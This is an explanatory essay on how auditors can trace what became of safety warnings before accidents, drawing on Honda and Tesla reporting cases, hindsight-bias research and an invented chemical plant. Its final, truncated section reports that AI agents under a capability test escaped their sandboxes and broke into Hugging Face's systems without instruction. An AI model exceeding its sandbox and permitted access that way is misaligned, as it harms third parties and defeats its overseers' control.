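The test also depends on who reads the sample. If that person shares the first readers' idea of what counts as relevant, they may all miss the same warning. The auditor can mix in some documents she knows are relevant, without saying which, and see whether the reader picks them out.

### Honda's missing claims

American law requires carmakers to send NHTSA regular "early warning" reports, which the agency uses to look for defects. The reports must include claims that a vehicle caused a death or an injury. Honda failed to report 1,729 of these claims between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Even careful sampling would not have exposed part of this gap, because Honda was using the wrong definition of what it had to report.

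An outside group helped expose the problem. In October 2014 the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, alleged in an open letter to NHTSA that Honda was not reporting every claim, the public radio station WVPE reported. NHTSA opened an audit on 30 October. Honda blamed data-entry and programming errors, which it said a third-party audit had found after regulators demanded information, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*.

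In a settlement with NHTSA that December, Honda acknowledged "systemic failures" in the databases and tools it used to prepare the reports. It also admitted that it had interpreted "notice" too narrowly and had wrongly excluded some documents in which third parties told it of deaths and injuries. A reviewer who accepted that interpretation could have sampled any number of the excluded documents without finding a mistake. A better test would have been to compare the reports with a source that did not depend on Honda's interpretation, such as court records of lawsuits against the company.

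Honda paid $70 million, half for the missing death and injury claims and half for failing to report warranty claims and certain other information. It also agreed to write new procedures, train its staff and complete two third-party audits of its reporting. The total of 1,729 may not have been final, because the full extent of the problem was still being assessed, according to the settlement.

NHTSA's *Honda EWR Reporting* (2016) records that the regulator closed its audit on 21 April 2016, citing the settlement, Honda's admissions and Honda's completion of the actions it had agreed to take. It added that closing the audit was not a determination of how well Honda had performed under the settlement. An auditor therefore could not use the closure as evidence that Honda's later reports were complete.

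### Tesla's late crash reports

NHTSA's audit of Tesla began with crashes that the company reported, but months late. Since 2021 the regulator has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Most of the reports in question were due one or five days after Tesla received notice of the crash, but some were submitted several months or more after the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis, according to NHTSA (2025).

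The audit opened on 19 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

In its letter of 25 September, NHTSA listed 123 reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. The reporting deadline runs from that notice, so a long gap between a crash and its report does not in itself prove that Tesla broke the rule. NHTSA also asked about the source of the notice. For some crashes, Tesla had given the source as an "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what employees had done to discover these crashes and when the first employee was told.

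A list of late reports can include only crashes that Tesla eventually reported. To look for others, NHTSA asked the company to search its consumer complaints, warranty claims and similar records since August 2021 and list every reportable crash that it had not reported. This would have compared Tesla's records directly with its crash reports, although Tesla would have made the comparison itself.

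NHTSA dropped that request from a revised letter on 10 October and instead asked how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits, especially when the vehicle's data did not support the allegation. It asked why Tesla had not reported a crash described in the press that killed four people. It also asked whether Tesla had finished checking its older data and which of its sources might still be incomplete. The answers could reveal a fault in the process, but they would show much less clearly than a full list how many crashes were missing.

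The revised letter also moved the deadline for Tesla's reply from 6 November to 21 November. By January 2026 the deadline was 16 January, according to the memo about the traffic-law investigation. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since then, so it is unclear how many crashes, if any, went unreported, or whether Tesla's repair worked.

Another NHTSA investigation gives some reason for doubt. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns crashes in conditions such as glare and dust. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. NHTSA believed Tesla may therefore have under-reported the relevant crashes for part of the period. One crash in the investigation is also among the 123 late reports.

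The same investigation suggests why delays matter. Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the system that detects when the cameras cannot see properly. If the report prompted the update, which the timing does not prove, an earlier report might have brought the work forward by months. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified.

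### What no search can recover

Some warnings leave no record. An operator may notice that an alarm has stayed silent and say nothing, or mention it to a supervisor who has since died. Interviews can recover some spoken warnings, but people forget, and after an accident they may also remember being more worried than they were. The two-source estimate does not help with events that neither source could have recorded. If short failures at the plant appeared in neither the paperwork nor the stored data, the overlap between those records would not reveal them.

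Deleted records sometimes leave traces. A numbered series of reports may have a gap, or a busy email account may contain nothing for three weeks. The auditor can then look for backups and ask correspondents for their copies. If these are gone too, she can establish that records are missing but not whether they contained a warning. She should state which records are missing, for what dates, and whether someone deleted them deliberately or a computer overwrote them on schedule. At the invented plant, if the level readings from before March have been overwritten, she can't know whether the float had already stuck unnoticed in January.

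## How does an auditor test whether a warning was really closed?

Many of the warnings on the auditor's list will already be marked as closed. To test whether each one really was, she follows it from the day it arrived to the day of the accident.

### Tracing one warning

One warning at the invented plant came from the insurer's engineer, who pointed out that nobody tested the high-level alarms with liquid. Technicians lifted each float by hand instead. The plant's action list shows this warning as closed. The auditor asks seven questions about it and looks for a dated record to support each answer.

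| Question | What she finds | Where she finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew, and when? | The plant manager received the comment in April, 29 months before the overflow | The insurer's letter |
| What analysis did anyone do? | An engineer tried both tests on two tanks and found that a hand can lift a float that is too stiff for the liquid to raise | A one-page memo from June |
| Who decided what to do? | The plant manager | Minutes of a July meeting |
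| What did the plant promise? | Technicians would test every alarm with liquid every three months | The manager's reply to the insurer |
| What did people do? | Technicians tested all 12 tanks with liquid in October and again in January | Test sheets, and matching rises in the stored level data |
| Who verified it? | A shift supervisor watched the October tests, and the manager closed the action in November | The supervisor's signature and the closure entry |
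| Did it still work on the day of the accident? | No. In March, 18 months before the overflow, a maintenance planner had changed the job back to the hand test | The change history of the maintenance schedule |

The plant handled the comment well for almost a year, and an auditor who checked only the closure entry would have passed it. In this case, the planner told the auditor that a liquid test put a tank out of use for half a day. The schedule didn't explain why the plant had introduced the test, so he saw no reason to keep it.

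The auditor can't conclude that his change caused the overflow. A liquid test that spring or summer might have caught the float sticking, but it might also have passed, because the float worked most of the time. She finds that the plant no longer had a safeguard it had promised.

### The possible verdicts

| Verdict | What the records show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never assessed | The warning arrived, but nobody worked out what it meant | The alarm failures in March and June |
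| Risk accepted with reasons | Someone with the authority to do so decided to live with the danger and wrote down why | A proposal for an automatic cut-off, described below |
| Action promised but not done | Someone made a commitment, and no work followed | The new fire safety guidance promised after Lakanal House |
| Action done but inadequate | The work took place but left the danger largely as it was | The indicator light at Three Mile Island |
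| Action done and later undone | The remedy worked until somebody removed it or let it lapse | The liquid tests |
| Properly closed | The action dealt with the danger and still worked on the day of the accident | A faulty gauge on another tank, which the plant replaced and has tested since |

A warning refused without reasons belongs under "never assessed" unless other evidence shows that someone considered it. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow door open, killing 193 people. According to ESReDA, employees had raised concerns about open doors five times, and one had suggested lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The inquiry concluded that the disaster might well have been prevented if the suggestion had been seriously considered.

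When the records are too incomplete to support any of the six verdicts, the auditor should record that she could not determine what happened, because a guess in either direction would distort her totals.

### When accepting a risk is legitimate

No plant can remove every danger, and money spent on a small danger cannot be spent on a large one. A manager who considers a warning and decides to do nothing may therefore have followed it up properly.

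Suppose that three years before the overflow a supervisor at the plant proposed a device that would stop the pump automatically at 95 per cent. The manager turned it down, writing that it would cost £40,000 and that an operator watched the gauge whenever the pump was running. Both reasons are sensible if true, but in the March failure the operator was looking at the gauge only by chance, so the second reason no longer held, if it ever had. Somebody should have reopened the decision that morning. The NRC and the nuclear industry made a similar assumption in 1993, that somebody would notice a leak before it could corrode a reactor lid.

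A record of an accepted risk therefore needs to include the conditions the decision depends on and what would prompt a review. It should also describe the danger, how likely and serious people thought it was, the alternatives they considered, and what those would have cost. A review date helps, since conditions can change without anyone noticing.

The record must also show who decided. *RCA2*, a guide to hospital investigations from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, says that only an organisation's top leaders can accept a risk on its behalf, and that they should not delegate this. If they reject a proposed action, they should write down the reason and give it to the investigating team, which can then look for another remedy. At the plant, the supervisor might then have proposed a cheaper device.

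### Grades of evidence

A tick in the list of actions is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that someone marked the action as done. A document is better, especially if its author wrote it at the time and had nothing to gain from closing the warning. A physical inspection can establish that equipment is there, and a test under working conditions can establish that it works.

The difference between the first two grades can be large. *Can hospital audit teams identify case management problems, analyse their causes* examined how five hospitals in Benin reviewed cases in which women nearly died around childbirth. The hospitals put solutions in place for at most 19.3 per cent of the problems they found, but documented them for only 8.5 per cent. An auditor who accepted only documents would get a figure less than half as high. Some of the undocumented solutions may have been real, and the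 researchers may have stopped looking before slower ones were finished.

A test also has to resemble working conditions, and lifting a float by hand does not. For a change in how people behave, the nearest equivalent is watching them at work. IHI gives the example of a device meant to get hospital staff to clean their hands more often. Someone could watch 100 encounters between staff and patients over seven days and expect staff to clean their hands in 95 per cent of them. Meeting that target would confirm that behaviour had changed. To find out whether the change helped, the hospital would need a separate measure, such as a 20 per cent fall in the infections that staff pass to patients.

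Opinions about whether an action worked are a poor substitute for such a measure. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations, cites a study in which local managers rated 277 completed actions. They judged 84 per cent to have made things better or much better and none to have made things worse. The managers may have been right, but none of the studies in the review had comprehensive data on whether the incidents happened again.

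A follow-up auditor arrives after the accident, when the float may already have been damaged or replaced, so she would learn little about its condition in September by testing it. The control system's stored data can help, because every time the level passed 90 per cent in normal operation, the alarm was in effect being tested.

She needs enough of these occasions, though. Suppose an alarm on another tank used to stay silent at one high level in five. The plant fitted a new sensor, and the alarm has sounded at all three high levels since. Even if the new sensor were no better than the old one, three successes in a row would happen about half the time:

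0.8³ ≈ 0.51

The alarm would have to sound 14 times in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

The timing of a check also matters. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of health-care risk managers, recommends a meeting within 60 days of the end of an investigation to review the actions, and an audit or evaluation to confirm that people have kept to them for 12 to 18 months. At the plant, the early meeting would have found the liquid tests going well or about to start. A check a year after closure would have found that they had stopped, ten months before the overflow.

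### Sampling the closed actions

Tracing a single action can take days, and the plant has 200 actions marked closed, so the auditor can check a random sample, as long as she draws it herself from the full list and does not let the maintenance manager choose.

She picks 59, inspects or tests each one, and finds that all of them pass. The calculation is the same as for the discarded documents. If 5 per cent of the closures were bad, the chance that all 59 were sound would be:

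0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the closed actions failed, or 10 out of 200. The formula is slightly too cautious here because the 59 actions in her sample make up more than a quarter of the list. An exact calculation lowers the limit to 8.

If four of the 59 fail, the picture changes a good deal. The best estimate of the failure rate is now:

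4 ÷ 59 ≈ 6.8 per cent

That implies about 14 bad closures among the 200. The upper limit is about 15 per cent, or 30 actions (27 by the exact calculation). At that rate, a sample of 59 would contain four or fewer failures only 5 per cent of the time. The auditor has found four bad closures, and there are probably about ten more among the 141 actions she has not checked.

She should next look for what the four have in common. If the same contractor did three of them, she has good reason to check the rest of that contractor's work.

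A random sample is a poor way to protect against one disastrous failure. Suppose that ten of the 200 actions guard against a large spill, and that one of those ten is bad. The chance that the sample leaves it out is:

141 ÷ 200 ≈ 70 per cent

The auditor should check all ten and draw her sample from the other 190. She cannot show from a modest sample that nearly all 200 are sound. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than one had failed, she would have to check 155 of them.

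All of this assumes that her check exposes every bad closure. If she only reads the paperwork, and the paperwork reveals only half of the bad closures, 59 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. She may learn more from a better test than from a bigger sample.

### The Chemical Safety Board's survey

Tinney describes a 2015 survey in which the CSB tried to find out whether the changes it had recommended had lasted. The survey began with the 201 recommendations that the board had closed over five fiscal years. Staff set aside 25 that had ended in an unacceptable response, had received no reply or no longer applied. They also removed 14 recommendations for changes to industry standards, after confirming separately that those changes were still in place.

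Staff chose 17 of the remaining 162 recommendations by judgement, favouring those that required continuing work, such as refresher training, or that could make a large difference to safety. They checked six in public sources and posted nine questionnaires about the other 11, with two of the questionnaires covering two recommendations each. They may have sent only nine because American law requires an agency to get approval from the government's budget office before surveying ten or more members of the public.

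Eight questionnaires came back. All 16 recommendations for which the CSB had information were still in effect, though recipients had changed how they carried out five of them. BP's board, for example, had expanded the safety indicators it adopted after the Texas City explosion. Honeywell reported that one site had stopped using a particular chemical, so its procedures for rejected cylinders no longer applied there.

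The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the CSB relied on the recipient's own answers for ten of the 16 recommendations. The form sent to the chemical company DuPont had "yes" and "no" boxes for whether employees still received refresher training on alarms. A company that had let the training lapse would have had to admit this to the agency that had recommended the training.

Staff did not choose the 17 in the sample at random, so Tinney went too far in concluding that they could generalise from it to the CSB's recommendations as a whole. Even for a random sample of 16 with no failures, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 17 per cent, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05.

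In 2011, the inspector general's auditors examined the CSB's policies and data themselves and found that nearly half of its completed actions needed more work. The difference in method probably explains some of the gap between the two exercises, but perhaps not all of it, because they covered different recommendations.

### Weak actions and strong ones

An organisation can complete an action as promised and still leave the danger in place. After a serious incident, hospitals usually carry out a "root cause analysis", which is meant to produce corrective actions. Researchers have graded these actions by how likely they are to work.

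The scale comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which adapted it in 2001 from one used in industrial safety. A strong action, such as tubing that physically can't connect to the wrong device, does not depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Weak actions include training, new procedures and warnings. Checklists are in between. At the invented plant, the automatic cut-off would be a strong action and an instruction to watch the gauge a weak one. An extra alarm would also be weak, because somebody has to hear it and respond.

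Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, applied the scale to every root cause analysis of the most serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. The 227 analyses contained 1,137 recommendations, of which 8 per cent were strong, 44 per cent medium and 48 per cent weak. Seventy-two per cent of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. The most common proposals were to revise a policy or document and to train staff.

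These grades are predictions based on the type of action, and they can be wrong, since training can work well and an engineer can install a badly designed device. IHI accepts that weak actions are often necessary, but considers them unlikely to be enough on their own. An auditor who finds that a hospital answered a serious warning only with a memo should at least ask whether that was adequate.

A newer study examined whether hospitals finish what they propose. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* (2024) followed 148 corrective actions from 67 events at one academic medical centre. The events came from 2020 and 2021, and the researchers tracked the actions through 2023. They could grade 135 of them, and the percentages they give for completion correspond to these numbers:

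| Strength | Actions | Completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 84 | 82 | 97.6 per cent |
| Intermediate | 36 | 29 | 80.6 per cent |
| Strong | 15 | 11 | 73.3 per cent |
| All graded actions | 135 | 122 | 90.4 per cent |

More than a quarter of the strong actions were unfinished, but a manager who saw only the last row would probably be satisfied. A completion target could make this worse, because the easiest way to meet one is to propose more training. The exact completion rate for strong actions is not very informative, because there were only 15 of them at one centre and one more completion would raise the rate by almost seven percentage points. However, the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

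National investigators have not done better at proposing strong actions. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) graded 39 recommendations from England's patient safety investigation body and rated 36 as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. One reasonable defence is that a national body can hardly redesign the equipment on a ward, and may expect hospitals to turn its policies into stronger actions. But the researchers' interviews suggested that this step was difficult.

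### Explaining why follow-up failed

Once a verdict establishes where the follow-up stopped, the auditor can start to explain why by checking who was responsible for the action. IHI wants one named person to be responsible for each action, with a completion date and enough authority and resources to do the work. It treats a committee in that role as a sign that the process is failing. Many hospitals fall short of this. *Experience feedback committees*, a study of hospital departments, found that 22 per cent of 206 corrective actions had no named person responsible, and only 26 per cent had a deadline. *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* found that 55 per cent of 140 reviews in the UK and Ireland gave a timeline and a responsible person, and 14 per cent included an audit.

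Even the named owner of an action may not feel responsible for it. ESReDA observes that people in operations often have little commitment to recommendations that safety specialists wrote without them. Managers also change jobs, and a successor may not know why an action matters. The auditor should therefore compare the dates of a stalled action with the dates when its owners changed jobs.

People often blame unfinished actions on a lack of money, which the auditor can test. If a manager refused a request for money, there should be a record of the request, and the refusal was a decision to accept the risk. If nobody asked, she needs to find out whether they assumed the answer would be no or had not got round to asking. She can also compare cheap and expensive actions from the same period. If the cheap ones were just as late, money is probably not the main explanation. A shortage of money could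 explain the unfinished strong actions at the medical centre, but so could a shortage of time or the need for several departments to agree.

An auditor can learn more from the history of a deadline than from its current date. An action that is two months late because of a supplier should be judged differently from one that a manager has postponed eight times without giving a reason. The auditor should find out who approved each extension and ask what protected the plant in the meantime.

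Failures are hardest to see when separate teams each held part of the information. Peerally and colleagues interviewed 11 senior people at national organisations that received recommendations and held group discussions with 12 of the investigators who wrote them. One investigator reported spending half the time trying to work out whom to speak to in the larger bodies, and another described departments that might not talk to each other. Recipients complained that they were overwhelmed by recommendations from many sources, and that some came without an estimate of the cost or the size of the problem. One organisation entered only the highest-profile recommendations into its tracking system.

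To find such a gap, the auditor lists what each team knew on the day of the decision. When the planner at the invented plant dropped the liquid tests, the engineer had the memo showing that the hand test was unreliable, and the manager knew about the promise to the insurer. The planner had only the maintenance schedule and the knowledge that a test put a tank out of use for half a day. If the engineer had written the reason for the tests in the schedule, the planner would probably have asked somebody before changing it.

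## Was it a warning at the time, or only afterwards?

The most serious objection to the auditor's work at the invented plant is that she knows a tank overflowed. The planner did not know this would happen when he dropped the liquid tests 18 months earlier. She searched backwards from the overflow, so the silent alarms of March and June stand out from everything else in the defect log. The people on shift saw those two entries among hundreds about leaking valves and broken lamps, nearly all of which led to nothing.

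### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made this argument in 1962 about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Stanford University Press's summary of her book, *Pearl Harbor*, Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But several government agencies each held different parts of the information. Some signals disappeared in the "noise" of others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some of the rest, and secrecy rules kept others from circulating.

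Her argument does not excuse everybody. If no one in Washington was in a position to combine the signals, an auditor could have discovered that before the attack, without knowing what was coming. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article that the CIA later declassified, offers a less forgiving reading, which emphasises national stereotypes and wishful thinking among intelligence officers. On that view, the officers had useful signals and misread them.

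An organisation cannot defend itself just by showing that a warning was ambiguous. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, examines two cases in which military planners counted on receiving a clear warning, with catastrophic results. Most real warnings are unclear, so the auditor has to ask how a sensible person would have responded to one.

### Fischhoff's experiments

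The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. Fischhoff published his first experiments on it in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

Students at two Israeli universities read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. One event was a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were not told how it ended. Fischhoff gave the others an extra sentence stating which outcome had happened, but he named a different outcome to each group, so most of these students read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

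Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not.

He then changed the task. In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome but had to answer as if they had not. In a third, 94 students had to guess other students' answers, and most of the 94 knew an outcome that the other students did not.

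| The students' task | Comparisons in which the reported outcome seemed more likely | Average rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chances, knowing the outcome | 24 of 24 | 10.8 |
| Answer as if they did not know it | 13 of 16 | 9.2 |
| Guess the answers of people who did not know it | 14 of 16 | 8.7 |

The last task resembles an auditor's, because an auditor also has to work out how things looked to somebody else. Trying to set the outcome aside helped so little that the improvement could have been due to chance.

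The students also rated how relevant each fact in the description was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Its average rating was 4.28 among students who did not know the ending, 5.78 among those who read that the British won, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas won. An auditor makes a similar judgement when she decides whether a document counts as a warning. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's remark that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

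Memory does not reliably correct for hindsight. In a related study, people estimated the chances of events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. A witness who tells the auditor "I always thought that float would cause trouble" may be sincere but wrong.

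Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one from 2021. That study had 890 participants and found a fairly large average effect, 0.60 standard deviations, on the task of ignoring the outcome. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, gave the same task to 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. The atlas also lists a failed attempt from 2024, but its description is so close to the Brazilian study that the two may be the same.

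The bias therefore probably varies a good deal with the people and the task, so an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that later researchers have found it in many real settings as well as in experiments. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. Opening an audit report with a promise to avoid hindsight is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

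People can also learn from knowing the outcome. The overflow is good evidence that a sticking float was more dangerous than the technicians thought. The auditor should use that evidence to decide what the plant should do now, but she can't use it to judge what the technicians should have thought in March.

### What one alarm is worth

A signal can look damning after an accident even if it was only weak evidence beforehand. Suppose a company has 100 months of records for 50 similar plants, or 5,000 plant-months. Serious accidents happen in 1 plant-month in 500. An alarm sounds before 80 per cent of them, but it also sounds in 20 per cent of the plant-months without an accident.

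| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with an accident | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Quiet months | 998 | 3,992 | 4,990 |
| All months | 1,006 | 3,994 | 5,000 |

An investigator who studies only the ten accidents finds that the alarm sounded before eight of them, and may conclude that managers ignored an obvious warning. The managers saw the table from the other side. Out of 1,006 months with an alarm, only eight ended in an accident:

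8 ÷ 1,006 ≈ 0.8 per cent

That is four times the usual rate of 0.2 per cent, so an accident was more likely after an alarm. But more than 99 alarms in 100 were not followed by one. The manager of one plant would hear the alarm about 24 times in ten years, with about an 82 per cent chance (0.992²⁴) that none of those alarms came before an accident. Most managers would conclude from their own experience that the alarm was harmless.

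Whether a manager should have acted depends on the cost of acting. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *r* the share of that risk that a precaution removes, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. On average, the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than:

*p* × *r* × *L*

Suppose an accident would cost £20 million, counting injuries as well as damage. Putting a second person on every shift to watch the gauge costs £30,000 a month and would prevent half of the accidents. After an alarm, that is worth:

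0.008 × 0.5 × £20 million = £80,000

After an alarm, the extra watch is clearly worth paying for. In a month without an alarm it would be worth only about £5,000, so there is no reason to pay for it all the time. Shutting the plant for the month after an alarm would remove the whole risk, but that would be worth only about £160,000 and would cost £1 million. An auditor could fairly criticise a manager who heard the alarm and did nothing, but it would be unfair to criticise one who paid for the extra watch and had the accident anyway, merely because he had not shut the plant.

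The answer changes if the accident could be much worse. At a loss above about £125 million, even a 0.8 per cent chance would justify the shutdown. The answer also changes if several different signs appear together. The odds of an accident start at 1 to 499. A sign as good as this alarm is four times as common before accidents as in quiet months, so each independent one multiplies the odds by four. Three such signs raise the odds to 64 to 499, a chance of about 11 per cent, and the shutdown would then be worth over £2 million.

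The signs do have to be independent. If one sticky float sets off three alarms, the second and third add little to the first. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, describes the same problem for an intelligence analyst, who has to update her estimate from signals that may be independent or correlated. This is another reason for an auditor to count several documents about one failure as a single warning.

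### Judging without the outcome

The auditor needs procedures as well as good intentions to limit how much knowing the outcome affects her judgement. One is to rebuild the file as it stood on the day of each decision, with the documents that had reached the person deciding and the other problems competing for that person's attention. The planner's file, for example, would leave out the engineer's memo about the hand test. If the manager had read the memo, his file would include it, and the auditor can reasonably expect more of him.

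She should also look at similar warnings that did not come before an accident. Her list has 75 failures of level instruments and alarms over five years, and only one ended in an overflow. If engineers looked for the cause after most of the others, she should find out why nobody did so in March and June. If technicians cleaned the float and did nothing more almost every time, she should find out why that was the plant's usual response.

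Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings often go unnoticed, because it is rarely possible to prove that they averted a disaster. In this comparison, some of the 74 failures may have ended harmlessly because someone drained the tank in time. If the auditor counts those as false alarms, she will underestimate how much a failure meant, so she needs to record what people did after each one.

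Another safeguard is to have people rate the warnings without knowing which came before the accident. They would be like Fischhoff's students who never learned the ending. The auditor could mix the March and June entries with 38 others from the log, remove any later notes, and ask engineers from another company which ones they would investigate. If they chose the June entry and 15 others, that would support a finding that the June failure deserved an investigation. But she would also have to ask whether the plant had enough engineers to investigate 16 faults.

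Blind rating is needed even when the raters are experts. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which pilots judged decisions in simulated flights partly by their outcomes. Outcome bias differs slightly from hindsight bias because it affects how good a decision seems, not only how foreseeable the result was. Blind rating can reduce both, but it works poorly for a famous accident that the raters will recognise. The auditor also knows the outcome when she chooses the entries, so she should draw the other 38 at random.

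Finally, she can ask whether the organisation followed its own rules. If the plant required an engineer to examine any safety alarm that failed twice in six months, the June failure should have gone to one, regardless of what happened later. The finding against BP over the blowdown drum at Texas City is strong for the same reason. But an organisation with weak rules can pass this test too easily. At Reagan National, reviewers checked whether close encounters had broken any rules and missed the danger of those that hadn't.

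### When things end well

An auditor who guards against hindsight bias can become too forgiving, because people also tend to be wrongly reassured when a dangerous event ends well.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure, depending on the version they read. Only luck kept the near miss from being a failure, but people rated the manager about as highly as after a success. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

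In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this was sound reasoning, since a danger that repeatedly does no harm may be smaller than it seemed. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

At the invented plant, the harmless outcomes in March and June reveal little about how often an alarm failure leads to an overflow. If one failure in ten led to an overflow, two in a row would end harmlessly 81 per cent of the time. If one in a hundred did, the figure would be 98 per cent, so two harmless outcomes are likely either way.

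The effect also occurs outside space missions. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied how people prepare for storms. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss when making decisions about things such as flood insurance and evacuation.

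How people interpret a near miss seems to affect the risks they take later. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a town, people may conclude that the town is safe or that it was lucky. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) used settings that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

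Managers can probably influence whether people recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research on NASA, co-authored by the management researcher Peter Madsen, which found that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they understood the project's significance. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a guide from an American research organisation, advises collecting near-miss data according to how severe the outcome could have been.

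These experiments weaken the defence that a warning was clear only in hindsight. People may have dismissed a warning because earlier ones had ended well, a mistake they could have avoided at the time. The auditor should therefore judge the March failure by how close the tank came to overflowing and by the fact that luck prevented it.

### Does an audit discourage reporting?

Even a fair audit may do harm if it makes people afraid to report. An auditor may one day use a technician's fault report against him or his colleagues, but may find nothing if he never writes one. ESReDA already lists fear of blame among the reasons people stay silent. Taylor, Carhart and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving greater resilience to major events*, reviewed 12 major accidents and warned that good systems for learning may not be enough where critical voices are unwelcome or ignored.

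An organisation can protect people who report by promising not to punish them for honest mistakes they report themselves, and by keeping their names from their managers. If reports are fully anonymous, however, an auditor cannot ask the reporter whom else they told. CNA recommends sharing notable reports with the people they concern, to encourage others to come forward, but notes that this may not be possible with anonymous reports. A confidential scheme, in which a trusted third party knows the reporter's name, avoids some of these problems as long as people believe that the name will stay secret.

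The other reply is to judge the system before the individual. Fischhoff calls it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people for mistakes made in a fallible system without doing something to improve the system. Nobody had to approve the planner's decision to drop the liquid tests, and another planner might well have done the same, so disciplining this one would leave the plant at the same risk as before. The audit report can describe his role and the information he had without naming him.

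People should still answer for their decisions. Dillon and Tinsley argue that an organisation misses a chance to learn when it fails to hold managers accountable for near misses. This fits with Fischhoff's point if accountability means that managers have to explain a decision and change it, whether or not it ended badly. Punishing managers only after accidents mainly teaches them to hope for luck. But if an auditor finds possible deliberate deception, such as the Davis-Besse slides about the clean reactor lid, the auditor has to establish who wrote the material and what the writers knew.

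It is hard to tell how much an audit discourages reporting, because reports also fall when a plant becomes safer. The control system's stored data can help to distinguish these causes. Suppose that the system recorded 40 alarm failures in the year before the audit and 40 in the year after, and that operators wrote down 24 of them in the first year and 12 in the second. The plant is no safer, but the share of failures reported has fallen from 60 per cent to 30 per cent.

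## What became of the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using its agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

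OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour at least three times in the seven weeks before the intrusion. The company has published dates and some of its decisions, so outsiders can trace these warnings much as the auditor did at the invented plant. This is the best documented case of its kind in AI, although most of what is known about the decisions comes from OpenAI.

### The test and the intrusion

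The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular software flaw. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it puts on the models its customers use, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

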